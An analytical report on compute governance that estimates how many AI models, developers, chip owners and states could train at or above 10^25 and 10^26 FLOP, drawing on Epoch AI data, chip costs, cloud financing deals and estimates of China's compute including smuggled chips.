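Better algorithms create the opposite problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that they would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. At threefold, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep the caseload manageable therefore lets through models whose capabilities would once have required compute well above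 it. That may be tolerable in a reporting rule meant to cover only the leaders, but a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold over time, and the number of models and developers near it would rise.

### More models without more developers

Neither projection includes a forecast of the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as future work. The number of models can grow large even if few developers remain at the frontier. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep investing at the frontier, and they produce three models a year near the largest run in compute, yet the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030.

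The 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP could produce all 81 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast if each trained fewer than two a year above 10^26 FLOP from 2025 to 2028. New developers are still likely to join them, because a run of a fixed size gets cheaper over time. If the computing speed a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, the hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about a quarter as much after five years. The model count doesn't show how much of its growth comes from new developers.

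Kumar and Manning's "largest model share" gives at least an upper limit. It is the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the biggest run. If the share is s, then n runs of that size use n × s of the total, which can't exceed 1:

n ≤ 1/s

At most two developers could match the largest training run if it uses 50% of the compute used for all models, and at most twenty could if it uses 5%. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, which implies a share of about 20% and a limit of five developers. That limit applies even in 2030, when the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP has passed 200.

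The limit is much looser for developers slightly behind. If the biggest run takes half the compute, the other half is enough for ten runs a tenth as large. If the biggest run takes 5%, the remaining 95% is enough for 190 runs a tenth as large.

It also covers only the compute that developers spend on training. Using Kumar and Manning's figure of 40% for training's share of AI compute, a run that takes half of the training compute takes a fifth of all AI compute. If every chip switched to training, five developers could therefore work at that scale instead of two. The higher number is more relevant to a treaty whose members fear a sudden breakout.

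The largest run's share of the world's AI compute may well be rising. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year while total compute grew 2.5-fold, its share would nearly double each year, and the maximum number of developers able to train at that scale would nearly halve. This couldn't last long, because once the top labs hold most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. But for a few years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP could rise sharply while fewer developers could train at the largest run's scale.

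### The forecasts against the record so far

Judging by public estimates, both projections have been too high. About three models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, or five if the forum estimate for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is right. All five came out in 2025, but Epoch AI's median forecast for the start of 2026 was ten. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the known count is also below Epoch AI's conservative scenario (10) and the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval (12).

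There are almost no public estimates of training compute for closed models released in 2026. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August. All 35 open-weight systems had a training compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Stanford HAI, which publishes the annual AI Index, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The missing models are probably larger than average, so leaving them out biases the count of models above a threshold downward.

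Seven to nine undisclosed models would bring the count to 12, which is easy to believe given how many models the leading labs released this year. Reaching Kumar and Manning's median of 24 would take about 20 undisclosed models, which is harder to believe but not absurd.

The number of known models has grown more slowly above 10^26 FLOP than it did above 10^25, though the comparison is rough. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 26 months later Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It is now 22 months since Grok 3, the first known model above 10^26, and the count is three to five. Part of the difference must come from disclosure, and nobody has published a similar search at 10^26, but the actual number of models has probably grown more slowly too.

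One likely reason is that Epoch AI's projection ties the largest run closely to the largest cluster. In its median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear in 2026, about a year after the first above 10^26. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Tying up half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

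The assumption about the number of models has been more accurate. Epoch AI's trend implied 88 notable models in 2025, including those without a compute estimate. Stanford HAI counts 59 from the United States and 35 from China, or 94 from those two countries alone, though its count may include fine-tuned versions that Epoch AI leaves out.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks likely to hold. Even at the 2024 pace of about two such models a month, the 33 models of May 2025 would become about 119 by the end of 2028, within the forecast interval of 103 to 306. For the 10^26 FLOP forecast to hold, the pace must increase, because five models a year would give only 20 by then, less than half the lower bound of 45.

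### Public forecasting questions

Forecasting platforms mostly ask whether a single run will cross a threshold, rather than how many models have crossed it. The most carefully written example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), in which forecasters give separate probabilities that American and non-American developers will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The organizers rely on the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise on Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, they will consult experts. The model must be published before the deadline, so a run that finishes in May 2027 but stays secret until July doesn't qualify. If a model from before the question opened turns out to have passed 10^27 FLOP, the organizers will void the question.

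These rules make the question resolvable, but the answer could still be wrong. The organizers accept an Epoch AI estimate whatever its confidence label, so a model with a "speculative" estimate of 10^27 FLOP could have used only 3 × 10^25. Forecasters are therefore predicting what a developer or Epoch AI will publish.

One open item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is whether Epoch AI will estimate that a training run has used more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The question's creator plans to settle it around 1 January 2027.

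Manifold's market *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* was at 73% in May 2026, with a deadline at the end of the year. A yes resolution requires credible reporting that the run took place in China, with a valid calculation of the FLOP. One trader pointed out that Chinese labs increasingly train in Singapore and Malaysia, and those runs wouldn't count. The odds deserve little weight because the market had only 13 traders, and a purchase of 25 units of play money moved the price from 65% to 70%. The automated account that made the purchase reasoned that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B had used 15–30% of 10^26 FLOP, but the actual figures are about 3% and 8%.

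Two questions on Metaculus, another forecasting site, show problems with this kind of forecast. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The 31 forecasters put the chance at 90%. xAI released Grok 3 well before the deadline, but Metaculus annulled the question. It depended on an official finding, and no agency had much reason to make one after January 2025, when the federal reporting duty that might have produced it ended. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2030 but stopped taking forecasts in March 2025, so its forecast does not reflect later news.

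A good question about the count would need a few more rules than RAND's. Forecasters could predict how many distinct training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP Epoch AI's database will list on 1 July 2027, among models published by the end of 2026. The six-month wait would leave time for late estimates to be added. The rules would also have to specify whether a reasoning model trained from an older base counts as a separate run, and whether models with no compute estimate are left out.

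## How many companies can train, rent or own at frontier scale

Public evidence suggests that between one and four developers have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and that about nine have the chips and staff to do so. At least seven companies, and probably many more, own enough chips. These groups only partly overlap. OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other lab at the end of 2025 but owned hardly any of it, while some companies that own many chips, such as Oracle, rent most of them out.

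### Developers that have trained above a threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. For three of them (Inflection, Huawei and Aramco), the largest estimate is only 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25, so a small downward correction would remove them from the list. The other nine developers were clearly above the threshold in mid-2025.

Nobody has published a comparable search since, so any list for late 2026 involves some guesswork:

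| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Yes (Grok 3, Grok 4) |
| Anthropic | Yes | Probably (Claude Opus 4) |
| Google | Yes | Probably (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Possibly (GPT-4.5) |
| ByteDance, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai | Yes | No public evidence |
| Aramco, Huawei, Inflection | Barely, if at all | No public evidence |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Microsoft, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi | Likely or possible entrants since mid-2025 | No public evidence |

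The case for counting each entrant varies in strength. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, so a successor needed only 27% more compute to pass 10^25, and it would be surprising if none had. DeepSeek needed to triple the compute of its V3 model to pass that threshold. Microsoft had enough hardware in mid-2025, but none of its models appeared on Epoch AI's list. Amazon has an internal lab working on large models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

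A model's parameter count alone is weak evidence of how much compute was used to train it. The *Models Table*, a running list of more than 700 language models, gives Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro a trillion parameters. If the model used all of them for every token, its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens, a small dataset by current standards. If it used 40 billion per token, as a mixture of experts might, passing 10^25 FLOP would take about 42 trillion tokens.

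Between 15 and 20 developers have now trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, if most of the entrants have crossed that threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, xAI is the only firm case. The evidence for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is indirect, but all three had more computing power than xAI at the end of 2025, so it would be odd if xAI were alone.

### The chips needed for one run

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization, one H100 running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) performs:

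10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10^25 takes about 3,200. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million for the larger run and $14 million for the smaller one. Buying them at $36,000 each, including servers and networking, would cost about $1.2 billion for the larger run and $115 million for the smaller one. At 25% utilization, the larger run would need 51,000 chips. At the original utilization but with twice the time, it would need 16,000.

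Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. At 32,000 for each run of 10^26 FLOP, that is enough for about 620 such runs at the same time, or 6,200 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Some of those chips were still in boxes or half-built data centers. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Even the lower figure is enough for 375 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, gives a world capacity of 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, which fits a delay of about one quarter.

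The stock has grown a lot since then. The difference between Epoch AI's totals for the third and fourth quarters of 2025 implies fourth-quarter sales of about 4 million H100e. If quarterly sales kept growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate Epoch AI reports, cumulative sales reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, enough for more than 1,200 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

These conversions are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e from 8-bit ratings instead of the 16-bit rating used above, but this matters little because most chips' ratings rise by about the same factor at 8-bit. The database also doesn't subtract retired chips, but most of the stock is less than two years old.

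### Why hundreds of possible runs don't mean hundreds of developers

A developer needs many more chips than its final training run uses, because it must first work out what to train. Final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. Denain and Wu found that the share was also small at Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%), which spent $216 million and $141 million over recent 12-month periods, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

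These percentages make it possible to estimate how large a fleet a developer needs for one 10^26 FLOP run a year. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the run takes about 7,900 chip-years. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). If final runs take 9.6% of the R&D half, they get about 4.8% of the whole fleet's time:

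7,900 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 165,000 H100e

The calculation combines OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 figures, so it gives only the rough scale.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Rent at $2 an hour | Fleet needed for one run a year, on OpenAI's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $14 million | 16,500 H100e |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $140 million | 165,000 H100e |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | 1.65 million H100e |

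The end-2025 stock of 20 million H100e could support at most about 120 developers of this kind at 10^26 FLOP, instead of 620, and 12 at 10^27 FLOP. A company that matched MiniMax's higher ratio and served no customers could do a 10^26 FLOP run with about 35,000 H100e. But MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget would only just have paid for that run, and Z.ai's would have paid for it with a third left over.

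Most of the chips are also already reserved. Cloud companies sign multi-year contracts, and the largest labs have reserved capacity far ahead. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates the scale of these deals. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest technology companies were on course for nearly $700 billion in capital spending this year. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

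Large recent contracts suggest that $2 an hour may now be too low. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX, xAI's parent company, $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. Even if each chip is worth two and a half H100s, as Nvidia's newer GB200 is, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $300 million. A newcomer might pay less for older chips, but it would have to find 32,000 of them in one place.

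A large number of chips in one place isn't always enough either. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into latency problems and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis, with its other sites. In a synchronized training run, chips constantly exchange results, so one slow group can hold up all the others. *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese report on SpaceX's rental contracts, adds that xAI had mixed several generations of chips at Colossus 1, found it hard to train Grok there, and moved the work to Colossus 2. xAI had this trouble even though it had carried out two of the largest known training runs.

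xAI also shows how quickly a lab can lose people. By mid-May 2026, according to Huxiu, its pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five, and eight co-founders had left. Someone had also deleted core training data by mistake. A chip count would not have revealed these losses. xAI had more than enough computing power for another run the size of Grok 4, but it is much less clear that the remaining team could have carried one out.

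### What the five largest American labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column is each lab's median estimate divided by 32,000, which gives the number of 10^26 FLOP training runs the lab could have done at once if it had used all that compute for them.

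| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Possible 10^26 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 37 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 19 |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this figure to estimate the company's computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work. The 1.9 gigawatts would therefore support 1.3 million H100e if all of OpenAI's chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumes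 that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix, with a short delay, and arrives at 1.74 million.

The interval is wide mainly because the exact mix is unknown and because the 1.9 gigawatts might include cooling and other overheads, a possibility Epoch AI puts at 10%. A second estimate, based on spending, supports the result. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100e at prices of the time, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

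Anthropic's number is less certain because it comes mainly from a rival. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations for the gap, such as cheaper chips or capacity that arrived late in the year. The estimate also fits what is known about Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI thinks 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips were serving Anthropic at two sites, in addition to the Google and Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents.

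For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to separate the lab's computing power from the parent company's. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. The interval for xAI is the narrowest because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers.

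The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating compute if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably used less than half is therefore reasonable, but it depends on an installation delay that nobody has measured well.

Would-be competitors can't simply use the remaining compute, because it already runs recommendation systems, open-weight models, image and video generators, scientific models and the products of smaller AI companies. Some of it runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's data centers, where Microsoft sells access to them. The chips Microsoft uses for this equal perhaps a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI can't redirect them to training.

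All five labs had several times the 165,000 H100e that a developer with OpenAI's habits would need for a 10^26 FLOP run each year. Only OpenAI's median was above the 1.65 million needed for a 10^27 FLOP run, although DeepMind's was close. This may help explain why nobody has announced a run of that size.

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and ByteDance probably also belong in the group that could pass 10^26 FLOP. Each owns or can get enough chips and has a team that trains large models, but there are no published estimates of how much compute those teams have. Alibaba and Huawei are plausible too. Nine is a cautious count, and a company with a few billion dollars could probably join the group within a year or two if it could hire the right people.

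### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in its own TPU chips. Meta held about 2.3 million H100e. These are the latest published ownership figures, but the stock of chips has probably doubled since.

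Nvidia regularly discloses what share of its data-center revenue comes from its biggest customers, and analysts estimate how that share divides among them. To estimate who owns the compute, Epoch AI reconciles the two, checks the result against the companies' capital spending, and credits Google and Amazon with their own chips. Because of those chips, the hyperscalers own 71% of all compute although they account for only a little over half of Nvidia's data-center sales.

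SpaceX and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, also own far more than 32,000 H100e, bringing the number of companies that can be named with confidence to seven. Chinese companies together hold just over 5% of the total. That leaves about 24% of the 20 million H100e, or 4.8 million, for everyone else, including SpaceX and CoreWeave. Subtracting SpaceX's roughly 600,000 leaves about 4.2 million, enough for at most about 130 more companies to own the 32,000 each would need for a 10^26 FLOP run. The true number must be far lower, since CoreWeave owns much of the remainder and thousands of universities, governments and firms own small clusters.

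No public source breaks that last group down by owner, so the seven named owners are a minimum. A treaty based on that list would leave out an unknown number of companies with enough chips for a run above the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, a company needs only 3,200 chips, so by the same arithmetic there could be up to about 1,300 other owners.

### Why the biggest users own so little

OpenAI and Anthropic rent because their need for computing power has grown much faster than their ability to pay for it upfront. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. Cloud companies already had the land, power contracts and credit, and renting from them let the labs make monthly payments instead of one huge purchase.

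Newer arrangements use outside lenders instead of a cloud company's own money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to equip Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

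The buildings have separate owners. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers, which they will lease to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. A single Anthropic training run could therefore use machines owned by one shell company, in a building owned by another and leased to a third firm, with Google and Broadcom backing the debts.

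A treaty binds states, which must then impose its limits on companies through domestic law. If that law applied only to the owner of the chips, it would fall on AI XPV Platform, which exists to hold equipment and debt and has no say in what Anthropic trains. If it applied only to developers, the companies that control the power supply and can see how heavily a customer uses the machines would have no duties. The law would have to cover both the developer, which decides to start a run, and the data center operator, which can stop it. Biden's 2023 order came closer to this than an ownership rule would, because it covered developers and holders of large clusters.

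Ownership can also change suddenly. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over its lease or arrange for the machines to be sold. A training limit that hurt Anthropic's revenue badly enough might cause the default, and the chips could then go to a company that the original rules didn't cover. The obligations would need to apply to whoever uses the hardware next.

Published ownership data isn't precise enough to assign such obligations. Epoch AI attributes chips to the company that controls them, without applying strict legal criteria, and counts rented chips under the cloud company. Until recently it assigned every TPU to Google. A gigawatt of TPUs is roughly a million H100e, so the Anthropic deal could remove a few percent of world compute from Google's total without changing who uses it. Usage records are also imprecise. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists Anthropic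 as the user of Colossus 1 even in rows for 2024 and 2025, when xAI was training its own models there. To determine who trained what, an inspector would need dated records of every tenant.

Concentrated ownership of compute is useful to a government that wants to limit training. OpenAI, Anthropic and hundreds of smaller developers depend on a few cloud companies, so rules for the cloud companies would reach many developers. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute and are all American, so the US government could in principle regulate them all.

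Those companies, however, have their own interests in the AI developers they rent to. Google trains frontier models, rents chips to Anthropic, guarantees rent on Anthropic's future data centers, and is now a customer of SpaceX. A rule requiring Google to report on its chip rental customers would make it report on Anthropic, a competitor whose success it profits from.

### Entry and consolidation

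xAI is the clearest recent example of a developer giving up ground. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The Google contract followed in June. By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing power to the two companies, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Elon Musk had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

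xAI has not dropped out, though. When it rented out Colossus 1, it was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e. After the Google contract, and depending on how much of the site Anthropic takes, it could still have enough for many runs of 10^26 FLOP. It belongs on both the list of developers that have passed the threshold and the list of those with enough chips, but its place on the second is less secure than its hardware suggests.

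OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI put their combined share at 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

The figures for 2026 modestly support the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from about $3 billion in the first. At a constant price per chip, its compute would have more than tripled, to about 4 million H100e. At $2 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, the same spending would pay for only about 2 million. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If both labs end the year with about three times the compute they had at the start, they will have 20–25% of the operating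 total.

The leading US AI companies' revenue makes further growth likely. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the 12 months to August 2026. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A smaller lab with a good model may therefore be able to afford a 10^26 FLOP run but not the larger run that comes next.

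Other developments make entry easier. The cost of a run of fixed size is falling, and more companies are buying chips. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Google's TPUs are also becoming available outside Google, and Broadcom's shipments of them doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. These sales are more likely to increase the number of chip owners than the number of developers, since many of the buyers are cloud companies whose best customers are the existing labs.

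Borrowing has become easier too, but mainly for labs with powerful suppliers. Investors lent $4.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs without Broadcom's guarantee, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part of the debt. Part of the difference reflects the order in which lenders get repaid. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028 for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A startup with no revenue and no chipmaker behind it would find it much harder to borrow.

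Copying may help newcomers more than borrowing does. If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that learns this from the leaders needs much less of it. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to use as training data, and Huxiu reports that xAI trained a coding model on Claude's answers. As copying would suggest, MiniMax uses a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's even though Z.ai is much smaller and further from the frontier. Denain and Wu rightly treat three companies as too few to settle the question.

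The evidence that more developers will enter is stronger for a fixed threshold than for the frontier. More developers will probably pass 10^26 FLOP each year, since a well-funded startup can already afford to rent the compute for such a run. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs more than a billion dollars in rent alone, and supporting it takes a larger computing fleet than any lab had at the end of 2025, except OpenAI and perhaps DeepMind. The number of developers training at that scale could stay at five or fewer for several years.

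The count could also change at short notice. Musk has called Anthropic's rental of SpaceX chips short-term, and Huxiu reports that Anthropic initially committed to only six months. Google can leave its contract on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If both tenants left, SpaceX would have several hundred thousand idle chips to use for its own models or rent to a newcomer.

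## How many states hold enough compute to matter

In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the deal covers about 37,500 H100e, slightly more than a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Nvidia is American, and TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. A treaty could count these chips toward China, Japan, the United States or Taiwan, depending on whether it goes by their user, owner, designer or manufacturer, and the data center that houses them could be in yet another country.

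| Rule for counting a state | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| A developer there has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | 1 | United States |
| A developer there has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | 3 or 4 | United States, China, France, perhaps Saudi Arabia |
| A company there owns enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run | At least 4 | United States, China, Japan, Singapore |
| A large cloud company has AI chips on its territory | 33 | 24 of them with chips suited to training |
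| Those chips also belong to a domestic cloud company | 2 and a few more | United States, China, a handful in Europe |
| Its companies control a step of chip production that is hard to replace | At least 5 | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |

### Developers, owners and territory

The 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list come from four countries. Seven are American, three are Chinese, one (Mistral) is French, and one (Aramco) is Saudi. Aramco has only one model on the list, and it barely passes 10^25 FLOP. The likely entrants since then are all American or Chinese, so they add no new states. Poleg charts Epoch AI's model database by country and finds that the US and China now account for nearly all the training compute in it.

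Even this rule has awkward cases. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company, so the United Kingdom is on the list only if labs are classified by location rather than by who controls them.

The ownership count is a minimum because it relies on the few owners that have appeared in the news. It includes Japan because a Japanese company owns computing power that Tencent rents. It includes Singapore because of the cloud company Megaspeed, whose data centers held about 86,000 GPUs when Nvidia inspected them, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Most of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia, so a count by location would assign those to Malaysia instead.

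The most careful count by territory comes from Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They checked where nine cloud companies, three each from the US, China and Europe, keep AI chips. Together these companies have about 70% of the global cloud market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found 132 groups of data centers with AI chips, in 33 countries. Nine of those countries have only chips meant for running finished models.

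Hawkins and her colleagues then ask who owns the data centers and who designed the chips in them. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centers run by their own cloud companies. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, so the list would be even shorter if the chips also had to be designed domestically.

This count of places doesn't show how much compute each one has. The US has 26 of the 132 groups and China has 22, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese-language report on Yam News about the same data, so the gap is still widening.

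An older dataset of large GPU clusters gives a slightly different split. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the clusters' computing performance was in the US and 15% was in China, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the dataset's Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's clusters is public.

If everyone else holds the remaining 18% of chips, and the share was similar at the end of 2025, they had about 3.6 million H100e then, enough for about 110 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. The US could still claim jurisdiction over much of this compute, because international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside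 the US. American companies run 18% of the projects, but these make up 48% of the total investment and 56% of the investment in projects with a reported AI use. Projects run by Chinese companies make up 5% of the total investment.

These figures are rough because they include planned projects, stop in late 2024 and use money as a stand-in for computing power, and because 36% of the investment has no identified operator. But if American companies run about half of the compute outside both countries, the US government has some legal claim over roughly 80% of the world's AI compute. It may not be able to use that claim. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can claim the same building, and that the outcome depends on their enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

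### How much compute China has

China qualifies under almost any rule, but it is harder to say how much compute a treaty would have to account for there. Published figures for China's share range from about 5% to 18%, partly because they use different units.

Chinese companies own just over 5% of world AI compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a European scenario project, uses the same ownership data but measures in gigawatts, which puts the share at about 11%. The share is higher in gigawatts because Chinese companies have older and weaker chips, which need more electricity for the same work. The ratings in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) imply that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip performs 0.94 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.41 trillion for an H100 and 2.25 trillion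 for a B200.

China has about 18% of the chips by count, but many of them are H20s, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the rated speed of one H100. H100 equivalents (H100e) are the right unit for a cap on training compute, although gigawatts may be more useful to an inspector looking for buildings.

Whichever of these units is used, it is unclear how to count smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China in violation of export controls by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

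The number combines two estimates. The first scales up the publicly alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100e, to allow for undetected ones, and has a median of about 530,000. The second is based on reporting about the resale market inside China and gives about 700,000. The main unknown in the first estimate is the detection rate, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%. That range explains most of the width of the interval, and better statistics won't narrow it much.

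Epoch AI notes that the 300,000 H100e in alleged cases would be about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The ownership data give China a similar share, just over 5%, so they apparently leave out smuggled chips. Including smuggled chips raises China's total to about 1.9 million H100e, or 9%, close to the roughly 10% share in the import data.

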